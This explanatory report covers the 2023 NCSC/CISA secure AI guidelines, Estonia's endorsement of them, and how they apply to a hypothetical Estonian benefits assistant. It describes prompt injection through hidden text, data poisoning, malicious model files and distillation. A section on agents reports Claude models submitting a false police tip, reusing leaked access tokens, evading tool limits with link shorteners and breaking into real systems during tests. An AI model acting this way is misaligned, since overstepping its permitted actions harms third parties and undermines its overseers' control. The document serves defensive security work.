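# Estonia's Information System Authority and the 2023 Guidelines for Secure AI System Development

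## What Estonia signed in November 2023, and why

In late November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, about 20 pages of advice on protecting artificial intelligence systems from attack. The 17 guidelines cover four stages of a system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Agencies from 16 other countries also signed the document, including Estonia's Information System Authority (Riigi Infosüsteemi Amet, or RIA).

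The NCSC, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, led the drafting. In June 2023 its chief executive at the time, Lindy Cameron, had warned about the dangers of adding security to AI systems after the fact. The agency presented the guidelines as an answer to that problem in its press release of 27 November, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. The political setting was the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted on 1 and 2 November. According to Claire W, in the NCSC blog post *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, the summit emphasised building security into AI from the start, and the guidelines rest on that principle. They were published less than four weeks after the summit, so the drafting had probably begun before it.

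Governments at the summit had concentrated on "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. But when CISA announced the guidelines on 26 November, a day before the British launch, it stressed that they apply to all types of AI system.

Seventeen outside organisations contributed to the text. Eleven are companies: Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Imbue, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI. The other six are research bodies: the Alan Turing Institute, RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and two Stanford programmes, one on AI safety and one on geopolitics and technology. *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence*, a news item from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also lists Amazon,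 but the acknowledgements in the copy hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center do not. Several of these companies sell the models that the guidelines cover, so they helped to word responsibilities that would fall on them. None of the 17 organisations is Estonian. NCSC and CISA did not publish who drafted which part, and what RIA contributed, if anything, is unknown.

### Twenty-three names from 18 countries

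NCSC and CISA list themselves and 21 partners, a total of 23 bodies from 18 countries. Eight of the countries are European: the UK, Estonia, Norway, Poland, Germany, France, Italy and the Czech Republic. Four are in Asia (Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Israel) and three are in the Americas (the US, Canada and Chile). The other three are Australia, New Zealand and Nigeria. The US has three bodies on the list (CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI). Estonia, Japan and Poland have two each, and the other 14 countries have one each.

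Press counts differ mainly because writers disagreed on whether the total included the UK and the US. The NCSC correctly referred to "17 other countries" besides the UK. *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists both lead agencies separately from the 17, which would make 19 countries. Satter and Bartz's Reuters report, *US, Britain, other countries ink agreement to make AI 'secure by design'*, gives 18 in all. Yet the Reuters copy in Insurance Journal (2023) refers to 18 countries that signed "in addition to the United States and Britain", which taken literally makes 20. The number of agencies also varies. The NCSC's own press release lists only 22 because it leaves out Poland's digital ministry.

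Estonia's two entries are RIA and the National Cyber Security Centre of Estonia (NCSC-EE), which is a branch of RIA. *Cyber Security in Estonia 2024* (2024), RIA's yearbook, dates the branch's new name to March 2023, when it joined what the foreword calls the "wider family" of such centres across Europe. Until then it had been RIA's Cyber Security Service. NCSC and CISA gave no reason for listing parent and branch separately. Australia's cyber security centre also belongs to a larger agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, but the two share one line.

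The Information System Authority (RIA) is a government agency of about 300 people. It runs systems that much of Estonia's public administration depends on, including X-Road, which state databases use to exchange data. Under the Cybersecurity Act, it also coordinates the country's cyber security and the prevention and handling of incidents, according to the Estonian government's *Cybersecurity Strategy 2024–2030*. Its incident response team, CERT-EE, registers attacks and warns the owners of vulnerable equipment. RIA also checks compliance with E-ITS, the national information security standard, which about 3,500 organisations must follow. Its cyber security branch had more than 100 people by the time of the 2024 yearbook, up from about 30 a few years earlier. RIA has also developed Bürokratt, an AI virtual assistant that answers citizens' questions about public services in everyday Estonian,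 according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

### What a co-seal commits an agency to

An agency co-seals another agency's guidance by adding its name and emblem as a sign of endorsement. Co-sealing has no legal force. NCSC and CISA "recommend" and "suggest" throughout the guidelines. They provide the information "as is" and accept no liability for loss or damage from its use, except where the law requires it. No one inspects providers against the guidelines or can fine them for ignoring them.

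Signing did not oblige RIA to apply the guidelines to its own systems, translate them or promote them in Estonia. Only the two lead agencies, the NCSC and CISA, took on a continuing task. Claire W wrote that they would review the guidelines regularly and that they welcomed feedback on their use. The text carries the UK's Open Government Licence, so any agency or company may copy and adapt it.

The style of the guidelines fits this status. Most of them describe in the present tense what "you", the provider, do; for example, you document your data and you monitor your inputs. Together they describe a well-run project that a provider can compare with its own.

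American officials made larger claims for the guidelines. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, called them "an historic agreement that developers must invest", and an unnamed senior official described them to Reuters as the first detailed international agreement on keeping AI safe from rogue actors. Satter and Bartz reported that the agreement is non-binding. "Agreement" is also a generous term, because government agencies agreed on advice, and the developers who are supposed to invest were not parties to it, apart from those who had helped with the draft.

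### The ideas behind the guidelines

NCSC and CISA use "AI" to mean only machine learning. Under their definition, a machine-learning application must contain a model, a component that lets a computer recognise patterns in data and put them in context without a human having explicitly programmed the rules. It must also generate predictions, recommendations or decisions by statistical reasoning. The definition covers a filter that has learned from past messages to recognise phishing, but not a chatbot that follows a hand-written decision tree.

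The guidelines are for "providers". A provider is a person, public authority, agency or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. This includes RIA, which develops Bürokratt, and would include a town council that hires a contractor to build an assistant and offers it to residents under the council's name.

NCSC and CISA say such systems need guidelines beyond general advice on secure software because they are exposed to adversarial machine learning. They use the term for attacks on weaknesses particular to machine-learning systems, including their hardware, software, workflows and supply chains. An attacker may want to make the model perform worse, to do things he isn't authorised to do, or to extract sensitive information about the model. NCSC and CISA give two example methods, and the council's assistant can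 illustrate both. Suppose it runs on a large language model, answers questions about benefits and reads the documents that residents upload.

The first method is prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and cannot reliably distinguish them. For example, an attacker could upload an application form with hidden white-on-white text instructing the assistant to include other applicants' details in its reply. If the assistant has access to those records and follows the instruction, the attacker gets the data without breaking into anything. A firewall would let the form through as an ordinary document.

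Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. If the council retrains its assistant on corrections that residents send in, an attacker could send several hundred that all give a false web address for the benefits portal. After the next round of training, the assistant may direct residents to a page that steals their passwords. Unlike the injected line, which affected one conversation, the poisoned data changes the answers for everyone, and the fault stays in the model until somebody traces it and retrains the model on clean data.

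Against these threats NCSC and CISA set a principle from general software security. Secure by design means that a product's maker takes responsibility for security and builds it in from the beginning. The two agencies and their partners had already worked the principle out in joint guidance for software manufacturers, with three priorities that they repeat for AI:

- "taking ownership of security outcomes for customers", so that a maker treats a customer's breach as its own problem even where the customer neglected a setting;
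- "embracing radical transparency and accountability", which in practice means being open about the weaknesses of one's own products;
- building the organisation and its leadership so that security by design is a top business priority, with the money and authority that go with it.

Secure by default is the narrower idea that a product's standard settings should protect users without their having to change anything. The council's assistant would come without access to other applicants' records, and an official would have to turn that access on deliberately.

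NCSC and CISA admit that all this takes "significant resources" throughout a system's life, and add that it avoids expensive redesigns later. That is plausible, and familiar from other software, but they give no figures for AI, so a small provider has to trust that the saving is real.

The document's most consequential argument is that providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. In the simplest case, one provider handles the data, algorithms, design and upkeep, and a user types something in and gets something back. NCSC and CISA observe that fewer and fewer cases are this simple, because providers build other people's software, data, models and remote services into their own products. The council's assistant, for example, might run on an American company's model, which a contractor has adapted with data from a third firm.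 Users can then hardly tell who is responsible for what, and they typically lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks. The party who can see a weakness and fix it should therefore be responsible for it. Where a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell users what risk they are accepting and advise them on how to use the component securely.

Davis Wright Tremaine connects this with the US National Cybersecurity Strategy, which also moves responsibility from users to producers. The strategy goes further than the guidelines, which don't change liability, by calling for legislation to stop software providers from disclaiming liability for vulnerabilities.

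The argument is awkward for providers in the middle of the supply chain. NCSC and CISA expressly include providers that incorporate somebody else's AI component among the users who lack visibility. Yet the guidelines are aimed primarily at providers who use hosted models or reach a model through an external interface, and many of them are in that position. The council's contractor is supposed to answer for residents' security while knowing little about the model it uses. It can do so only if the model's maker passes on the necessary information, which the maker doesn't have to do because the guidelines are voluntary.

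### Estonia's reasons

RIA is not known to have publicly explained why it signed. No explanation has turned up in its own news or from ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster, though RIA may have commented to an Estonian newspaper. Among the other signatories, the NSA (2023) announced its signature in a press release on 27 November, and New Zealand's NCSC announced its own a day later in a notice titled *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023).

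RIA did not mention the guidelines in two obvious places, its reviews of November and December 2023. The November review, RIA's *Olukord küberruumis* (2023) ("The situation in cyberspace"), covered a national cyber exercise, new advice for executives and a warning to about a hundred owners of WordPress sites. The December review, RIA's *Olukord küberruumis* (2024), reported on a talk about deploying machine-learning systems securely, which Dan Bogdanov of the Estonian technology company Cybernetica gave at a RIA event on 12 December. The day before the talk, Estonia (2023) addressed a United Nations working group on threats in cyberspace. The Estonian delegate asked states to keep security in mind "when building information systems" and praised trusted partnerships with other countries, but did not mention AI.

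What remains is circumstantial evidence, and it varies in quality.

The best evidence of why Estonia signed is a contract. RIA had commissioned Cybernetica to study the risks of AI and machine learning and how to reduce them. The work ran from August 2023, as Kamm (2023) told an audience that October in *Kuidas saame tehnoloogia abil riske leevendada* ("How can we use technology to mitigate risks"). RIA was therefore already interested in AI risks, and paying for work on them, about three months before the guidelines came out. After the study was finished, Lauri Tankler, head of research and development at RIA's cyber security centre, told Cybernetica that the agency wanted new technologies to carry "as little unnecessary risks to people's data, money and livelihood as possible". This is the closest thing to a stated motive, although Tankler said it in 2024 and was talking about the study.

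Estonia clearly depends on digital services. In its strategy, the Estonian government counts the country among the most digitalised in the world in its public services, and notes that security becomes harder as digitalisation advances. More than half of voters in the 2023 general election cast their ballots online. This dependence gives the state good reason to want secure software from its suppliers, most of whom it cannot supervise. In the same strategy, the government credits the United States with popularising security by design and by default, which suggests that it welcomed the thinking behind the guidelines. However, the strategy was published after Estonia signed the guidelines, and dependence on digital services would explain an interest in nearly any cyber security document.

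The cyberattacks of 2023 are weak evidence of why Estonia signed. RIA registered 3,314 incidents with an impact that year, about a quarter more than in 2022. It also counted 484 denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a website or service with traffic until it fails, an increase of 60 per cent. RIA's *September was a month of denial-of-service attacks in Estonian cyberspace* (2023) reports a campaign against twenty websites early that month, and another attack in September stopped online train ticket sales for close to a day. RIA linked many of these attacks to Estonia's support for Ukraine. They hit websites and ticket systems, and secure AI development would have prevented none of them. In the best-known incident of that winter, hackers disabled the controllers of eight boiler plants on 30 November, as RIA (2023) reported. That was three days after the British launch, so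 it cannot have influenced Estonia's decision.

In its yearbook, RIA calls AI a "game-changer", notes that criminals already use it to generate phishing attacks, and warns that it could become a powerful weapon for criminals and states. These remarks are about attackers who use AI, whereas the guidelines deal mostly with attacks on AI systems, which require different remedies.

Estonia's ties with its allies were another likely reason. Gert Auväärt, RIA's director of cyber security, wrote in the yearbook's foreword that "there are no solo actors in cyber space" and that relationships cannot be built when a crisis is already looming. Estonia had long worked with the UK. British, Dutch and Estonian partners had run Cyber4Dev, an EU-funded programme that helped countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean improve their cyber security. Estonia drew on 60 experts, who carried out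 220 assignments in 26 countries before the programme ended in 2023. There is less evidence that Estonia worked directly with American agencies. In December 2023 RIA referred Estonian companies to CISA's website for information on the boiler plant attacks, which shows that it read and trusted CISA's material, but not that the two agencies worked on a joint project.

Partnership cannot be the whole explanation, because other close partners did not sign, including the Netherlands, the third member of the Cyber4Dev consortium. Estonia and Norway were the only Nordic or Baltic states that did. It is not known which agencies the NCSC invited, so the others may have declined or never been asked.

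RIA probably co-sealed the guidelines because it was already studying the risks of AI, was building an AI assistant, and valued its ties with the agencies that led the work. Since co-sealing brought no duties and almost no downside, those reasons did not have to be strong. The low stakes may also be why RIA saw no need to explain its decision.

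## Designing and building an AI system under the guidelines

Eight of the 17 guidelines apply before a system goes live, four to its design and four to its development. NCSC and CISA describe good practice for each but seldom say what evidence would show that a provider has followed it. No inspector checks compliance, so a provider that wants to check its own has to appoint an assessor, such as an internal auditor, and decide which records that person should see.

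In an invented example, an Estonian agency that pays benefits wants an assistant to answer citizens' questions. The assistant sends each question through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) to a large language model that an outside company, the vendor, runs on its own servers. The assistant can also look up files in the agency's archive, which holds one file for each of 200,000 citizens. In the guidelines' terms, the agency is the provider.

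### Staff awareness and threat modelling

Under the first guideline, senior leaders and system owners should understand the threats to AI and the defences against them. Developers and data scientists should keep up with new attacks, learn secure coding, and help risk owners decide what to do, and users should get guidance too. People who lack this knowledge make dangerous decisions without noticing. The agency's head of benefits might ask for one master account that opens every file, because it is quicker to set up, and a developer who has never heard of prompt injection would have no reason to object.

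NCSC and CISA set no syllabus, frequency or pass mark for the training. An attendance list would arguably satisfy the wording, but it would only show that people attended. Better evidence would be minutes of a meeting where a developer explained the danger of the master account and the head of benefits, who owned that risk, rejected the account.

Threat modelling, the second guideline, means working out in advance what could go wrong with a system, who or what might cause it, and how bad it would be. NCSC and CISA want providers to consider the effects on the system, its users, organisations and wider society if an AI component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly". "Behaves unexpectedly" covers failures without an attacker. The agency's list might include a citizen unknowingly uploading a letter that contains hidden instructions, an intruder at the vendor reading citizens' questions,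 and a new version of the model misreading payment dates. An agency that skips threat modelling will probably defend against the attacks it knows from its website but miss these three risks.

The record is a dated document that lists an owner and a decision for each threat. NCSC and CISA refer providers to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, which an assessor could use to look for gaps. They prescribe no method or scale, and no level of risk at which a project should stop. They come closest to setting a threshold in their introduction, where they say providers should treat the risks as critical if a compromise could leak confidential information or cause other serious damage. The benefits assistant clearly meets that condition, but NCSC and CISA do not say what the agency must do when risks are critical.

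### Training, adapting or calling a model

The third guideline, on designing for security as well as function, is the longest of the eight. It begins with the question of whether the task needs AI. If most citizens only want to know when their next payment arrives, an ordinary database query behind a button would tell them, without the risk that someone could use a crafted prompt to open another person's file. Seriously considering this alternative in an options paper would show an assessor that the agency had asked whether it needed AI.

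If the agency still wants a language model, it can train one, call one through an API, or adapt an existing one, usually by fine-tuning it (training it further on the agency's own examples).

| Choice | What speaks for it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new model | The agency picks the training data and can inspect all of it. Questions stay on its own servers. | The data, the training process and the finished model all become targets that the agency must guard, at great cost and with scarce staff. |
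| Adapt an existing model | It takes far less data and money. Questions can stay in house if the agency runs the model itself. | The agency inherits any flaw or poisoned data in the original. The downloaded file may contain hostile code, and the model may repeat personal details from the agency's examples. |
| Call a model through an API | There is little to build, and the vendor secures and updates the model. | Questions leave the agency. It cannot inspect the model or its data, and depends on the vendor to stay online and to announce changes. |

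NCSC and CISA ask only that the choice between training a model and using one through an API be "appropriate to your requirements", and almost any choice can be presented that way. The API is still the sensible choice for a small agency. The agency could hardly train a model that writes Estonian as well as the large commercial ones, and a vendor with a full-time security team will probably protect the model better than the agency could.

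The drawback is that citizens' data leaves the agency's control, and possibly the country. NCSC and CISA suggest making users log in and confirm before they send anything sensitive. That covers what a citizen types, but does not clearly cover the file, whose contents also go to the vendor whenever the model has to read them to answer. The agency would have to explain this on the confirmation screen, and should send only the fields that the question requires.

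### Why a model file counts as code

Suppose the agency decides to strip names and personal codes from questions before they go to the vendor, and downloads a small free model to do it. The downloaded model creates a security problem that the agency did not have when it used only the API. NCSC and CISA say that providers should treat third-party models as "untrusted third-party code", and scan and isolate them.

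Opening a model file can run an attacker's code, even if the victim never uses the model. The file consists mostly of weights, the numbers the model learned in training, but several common formats also let it include instructions for rebuilding the model, which the program loading the file carries out. Python's pickle format works this way, and so does the Lambda layer in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. A Lambda layer lets a model's author insert their own function. NCSC and CISA link to a public demonstration of a malicious Lambda layer that runs an attacker's commands.

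The agency should scan the model file for code, then first open it on an isolated machine with no network connection and no citizens' data. It should prefer formats that store only the model's weights, and check that its software library refuses to run embedded code by default. It should keep the scan report and the isolated machine's settings as a record. Neither would reveal poisoned weights, because such a file contains no hostile code and the model behaves normally until it receives the input that triggers the fault.

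### How many files one injection can reach

Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task requires. NCSC and CISA cover it in one line, but it is probably the most important part of the benefits assistant's design.

With the master account, the assistant can read all 200,000 files, so one successful prompt injection puts them all at risk. The agency can limit the risk to one file by tying access to the citizen who has logged in. If that citizen is the attacker, the file is their own and they gain nothing.

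Tied access reduces exposure far more than making the model resistant to injection can. If one injection attempt in 100 succeeds, each attempt exposes an average of 2,000 files under the master account (200,000 ÷ 100) and 0.01 under tied access. To match that 0.01 under the master account, the success rate would have to fall to one attempt in 20 million. No vendor guarantees that rate, and the agency could not run enough tests to check it.

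The limit of one file holds only if it is enforced outside the model. When the assistant requests a file, the archive's server should take the citizen's personal code from the login session and ignore any code that the model supplies. If the model fills in the code itself, a hidden instruction can make it fill in somebody else's, and all 200,000 files are again at risk. Even with the limit in place, an attacker who plants the same hidden text in letters that 500 citizens later upload could reach 500 files.

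An assessor can test in minutes whether the server blocks access to other citizens' files by logging in as one test citizen, requesting another's file and checking the server's log for the refusal. Under the guideline, providers should also explain riskier functions and require users to opt in to them, so file lookup should be off until the citizen turns it on.

### Restricting actions, tested against the agents of 2026

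NCSC and CISA call for "appropriate restrictions" on AI components that can trigger actions, such as changing files or sending output to other systems, with external fail-safes if necessary. Since 2023, models have become much better at acting as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, dated 9 October 2026, describes what the company's Claude models had done on real websites and provides a hard test of the advice.

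In the best-known case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the Philadelphia police later found the tip among their records, marked as spam.

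Other models got around technical barriers. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos 5 opened the settings file behind a local government's property map, found valid access tokens (strings that serve as passwords between programs), and used them to query the map's server directly. In another case, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and searched a database without paying the fee. Anthropic also found Claude using link shorteners to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool.

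No attacker was involved in these cases. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. A threat model that listed only prompt injection would not have covered them, which is a good reason for the guidelines to mention unexpected behaviour.

It is safer for the benefits agency to list what the assistant may do than what it may not, because, as the police case shows, whoever writes a list of forbidden acts will forget something. The assistant would have two functions, searching the agency's public guidance and opening the logged-in citizen's file, with no general web access and no way to submit forms. The property map shows a gap in how people usually practise least privilege. Limiting the assistant's account is little help if the assistant can read a file containing a more powerful key, so the agency has to keep its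 keys where the assistant cannot read them and block connections to every other server. A filter on web addresses must also check where a link finally leads.

Most of Anthropic's remedies restrict the model from outside. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a fail-safe of the kind NCSC and CISA had in mind, in which a separate classifier watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. After the October cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also conceded that training a model to behave well is not yet enough by itself. When Anthropic tested its new tools on the reported cases, they blocked all of them, but the company already knew about those cases.

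So the advice is still sound, but its weak point is the word "appropriate". An assessor in July might well have considered Anthropic's written instructions appropriate. The comparison is also limited, because these agents had open-ended tasks on the live web and Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. An assistant with two functions can go wrong in far fewer ways, provided that nobody adds a third function without repeating the exercise.

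### Trade-offs in choosing a model

The fourth guideline concerns the model. NCSC and CISA list competing considerations: how complex the model is, how well it suits the task, whether anyone can explain its outputs, what data it learned from, where its components come from, and whether hardening is worthwhile. One form of hardening is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them.

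The 2023 Guidelines for Secure AI System Development note that simpler, more transparent models may have benefits over large ones that are hard to interpret. The agency could use a small classifier to sort questions by department, so that staff can trace why a housing question went to the pensions desk. It could then use a large model only to write the answers, since the classifier can't write fluently, though nobody can fully explain why the large model wrote a particular answer. An agency that buys the most capable model for everything may be unable to explain a wrong answer to a citizen who lost money because of it.

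The guidelines assign no weight or minimum score to any consideration, and a customer of an API cannot assess some of them because vendors seldom disclose their training data or the size of their models. The agency's record would be a memo that compares at least two models against its threat model, states what the vendor would not disclose, and sets a date for reassessment. NCSC and CISA say providers should reassess "regularly" but give no interval.

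### Suppliers

The fifth guideline moves from design to development. Providers should hold AI suppliers to the standards they apply to other software, get components from verified sources, and be ready to switch to an alternative if a critical system's supplier falls short. If a supplier cannot meet the standards, the provider should follow its existing risk policy. This leaves a large loophole, because an agency with a lax policy can accept nearly any supplier.

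A misunderstanding with a supplier can lead to security incidents, as Anthropic has learned. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. Trying to reach an outside website from the test environment would have revealed the connection.

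The benefits agency should likewise check what its vendor tells it wherever it can. Useful records are a list of suppliers, the vendor's answers about its own security, the contract, the results of the agency's checks, and the results of a drill in which the agency switches to its reserve model for a day. The reserve model will answer differently, and the agency should find this out before the vendor has an outage.

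### What the 2025 guidance added on training data

The 2023 guidelines say little about training data beyond telling providers to check it, clean it and document its sources. Six agencies from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand, but none from Estonia, filled in much of the detail in May 2025 with NSA's *AI Data Security*.

The guidance explains how cheaply an outsider can poison data from the web. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have expired. Anyone who buys an expired domain controls what later users of the list download from it. Buying enough domains to poison a collection effectively often costs about $1,000, and in one case would cost $60. The remedy is for the curator to publish a cryptographic hash for each item, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file changes. Users then discard any item that no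 longer matches its hash.

Hashes do not help if the data was already poisoned when it was hashed. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can time false edits to be copied before a volunteer corrects them. NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. The suggested defences are to copy pages in random order or to freeze edits until someone has reviewed them, though NSA admits that subtle changes could still get past a human reviewer.

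The guidance sets out ten practices for organisations that train or adapt models, and some are much easier to audit than anything in the 2023 text. The original data carries a digital signature, and anyone who changes it signs the change. An append-only ledger records where each item came from. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developers abort the run and audit the whole database. An organisation that lacks the resources to vet data gathered from across the web should not use it for now.

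These practices would matter to the benefits agency if it began to fine-tune a model on citizens' corrections. The NSA wants user feedback to meet the same security standards as training data, and wants the model tested again each time feedback is added. If 400 false corrections arrived over one weekend, staff could use the ledger to find and remove them all, rather than guess which corrections to trust, and then retrain from the last clean version.

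The guidance helps the agency less when it is only an API customer. It can ask the vendor to certify that the training data contained no *known* compromised data, but a vendor that has never checked its data could truthfully sign this. NSA also calls filtering bad data "a best-effort endeavor" for which it cannot yet prescribe precise methods. The agency should ask for the vendor's test results along with the certificate.

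### Assets, documentation and technical debt

Under the sixth guideline, providers should know where each of their AI-related assets is, control access to it, and be able to restore a version they know to be good. These assets include models, data, prompts, user feedback, logs and the provider's own assessments of what its system could do wrong. Logs are the easiest to overlook. Even though the agency may have tied each file to its citizen, a year of stored conversations would contain the contents of thousands of files, and anyone who could open the log could read them all. NCSC and CISA therefore class logs as sensitive data. They also want providers to handle the AI's output according to the sensitivity of its input, and NSA later specified that output should generally have the same classification as the input. An inventory with a named owner for each item would satisfy an assessor that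 the provider knows where its assets are, and a dated restoration test would satisfy them that it can restore those assets. No one has said how fast the restoration should be.

The seventh guideline, on documentation, is the closest to a checklist. NCSC and CISA list what to record: sources of training data, intended scope, limitations, guardrails, hashes or signatures, retention time, how often to review, and likely failures. An assessor can check whether each item exists, but has no standard for how much detail is enough. The list also includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider gives a model before any user's question. If an employee shortens an assistant's prompt and deletes the sentence that tells it to refer appeals to a human, the assistant could start advising citizens on appeals by itself. An agency that keeps every version of the prompt with a date and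 an author can find the cause in minutes. For the vendor's model, the agency can record only the version name and the date, so it may miss a change if the vendor updates the model without changing the name.

The last of the eight guidelines deals with technical debt, the shortcuts that developers take to finish sooner and that create more work later. NCSC and CISA accept that AI projects will carry a lot of it, because development is fast and the field lacks settled protocols, and they ask providers to track it from the beginning. The master account is a typical case. The team launches with it and means to replace it in the spring, but two years later nobody remembers that it can open every file. A register would list the shortcut, its risk, its owner and a deadline. There is no set limit on technical debt, so an assessor would do best to look at how many entries the agency has closed and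 how many deadlines it has moved. The guideline also covers plans for retiring a system. When the agency replaces its assistant, someone has to cancel the vendor's access, delete the stored conversations and close the account that reads the archive.

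## Deploying and running an AI system under the guidelines

The other nine guidelines cover a system's launch and subsequent operation. Two later documents make them easier to check. The NSA and six other agencies from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand expanded both stages into concrete steps (NSA, 2024). *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, sets out what organisations "shall" or "should" do, which is easier to assess than the present-tense descriptions in the 2023 guidelines.

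The hypothetical benefits agency uses a small downloaded model to remove names and personal codes from citizens' questions before sending them to a vendor's language model. The NSA's advice is for organisations that run an AI system themselves, so it applies to the small model but not to the vendor's.

### Infrastructure

Under the ninth guideline, providers control access to their APIs, models, data and training processes, both during development and after launch. They also keep sensitive code and data in separate environments. The agency's developers would therefore work on a test copy of the assistant with made-up citizen data.

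The separation between the test copy and the archive tends to break down when a fault appears only with real data. A developer might copy 5,000 real files into the test copy, fix the fault and leave the files there, behind a password that the whole team shares. The NSA recommends phishing-resistant logins and firewalls that admit only listed connections. It also recommends that the person responsible for the organisation's cyber security be responsible for the AI system's too, so that a project team cannot set its own rules. An assessor can ask who has access to what, then try to open the archive from the test copy, because a logged refusal is better evidence of separation than a network diagram.

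### Two ways to steal a model

The tenth guideline is to protect the model continuously. An attacker can steal a model directly by copying its weights. They can then run it on their own machines, where its developer cannot monitor them, and take their time looking for weaknesses. The NSA recommends encrypting the weights, isolating their storage, keeping the encryption keys in a separate hardware device, and requiring two people to approve access, with the approval log as evidence that they did.

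The indirect method, called distillation, copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. The attacker sends the model a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains another model, the "student", to produce similar ones. The student is not an exact copy, and its quality depends partly on how many answers the attacker collects and how much computing power they have for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The student may also acquire the original's skills without its safeguards.

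A series of American accusations and the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) show how contentious distillation has become. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the alleged campaigns involved millions of exchanges with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

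The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes how the companies allegedly hid this traffic by opening fraudulent accounts, going through resellers that strip out identifying data, and using a grey market of relays known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one route, the traffic switched to another automatically. In some prompts, the companies asked a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, because providers usually hide that reasoning and it is valuable as training material.

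People usually reply that distillation is a common technique, and AI companies do use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The three agencies call it "legitimate and useful" in the release reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. In July, the Chinese ministry had dismissed earlier accusations as lacking evidence and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

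This reply does not address the fraudulent accounts and relays, which are the most serious part of the accusation if the agencies are right about them. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy is weaker. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

NCSC and CISA tell providers to put controls on the "query interface", where questions come in, but do not say what distillation looks like there. ETSI gives the example of limiting how fast a customer can send requests. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A rate limit alone would not have been enough, because the average of about 670 exchanges per account, spread over a few months, could pass for an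 ordinary busy customer. A provider also has to find links between accounts, such as shared payment details or near-identical prompts.

Even then it can be wrong, because a teacher who wants worked solutions may send the same prompts as a distiller. The three agencies suggested secretly altering the answers that suspects receive. The Next Web objects that an innocent customer would get worse answers with no way of knowing. That would be unacceptable for a public service, so the benefits agency should ask whether its vendor alters answers in this way.

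The agency's small model needs little protection from theft, since anyone can download it for free. The agency should still limit how many questions each citizen can ask per day, so that nobody uses the assistant to get free access to the vendor's model. If it fine-tunes the small model on real letters, it must also protect the new weights from theft, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from a model.

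### Checking a model file by its hash

NCSC and CISA ask developers to publish a cryptographic hash or signature of a model's files as soon as they have trained it. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Changing a single bit gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same code. When the agency downloads its small model, it computes the code and compares it with the developer's. If the codes differ, tampering or a faulty download has changed the file, and the agency should not open it.

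An attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and its published hash. A digital signature prevents this because the developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hashes of all the files in a model's package and signs the whole list, so that an attacker can't leave the weights alone and change a settings file without being detected.

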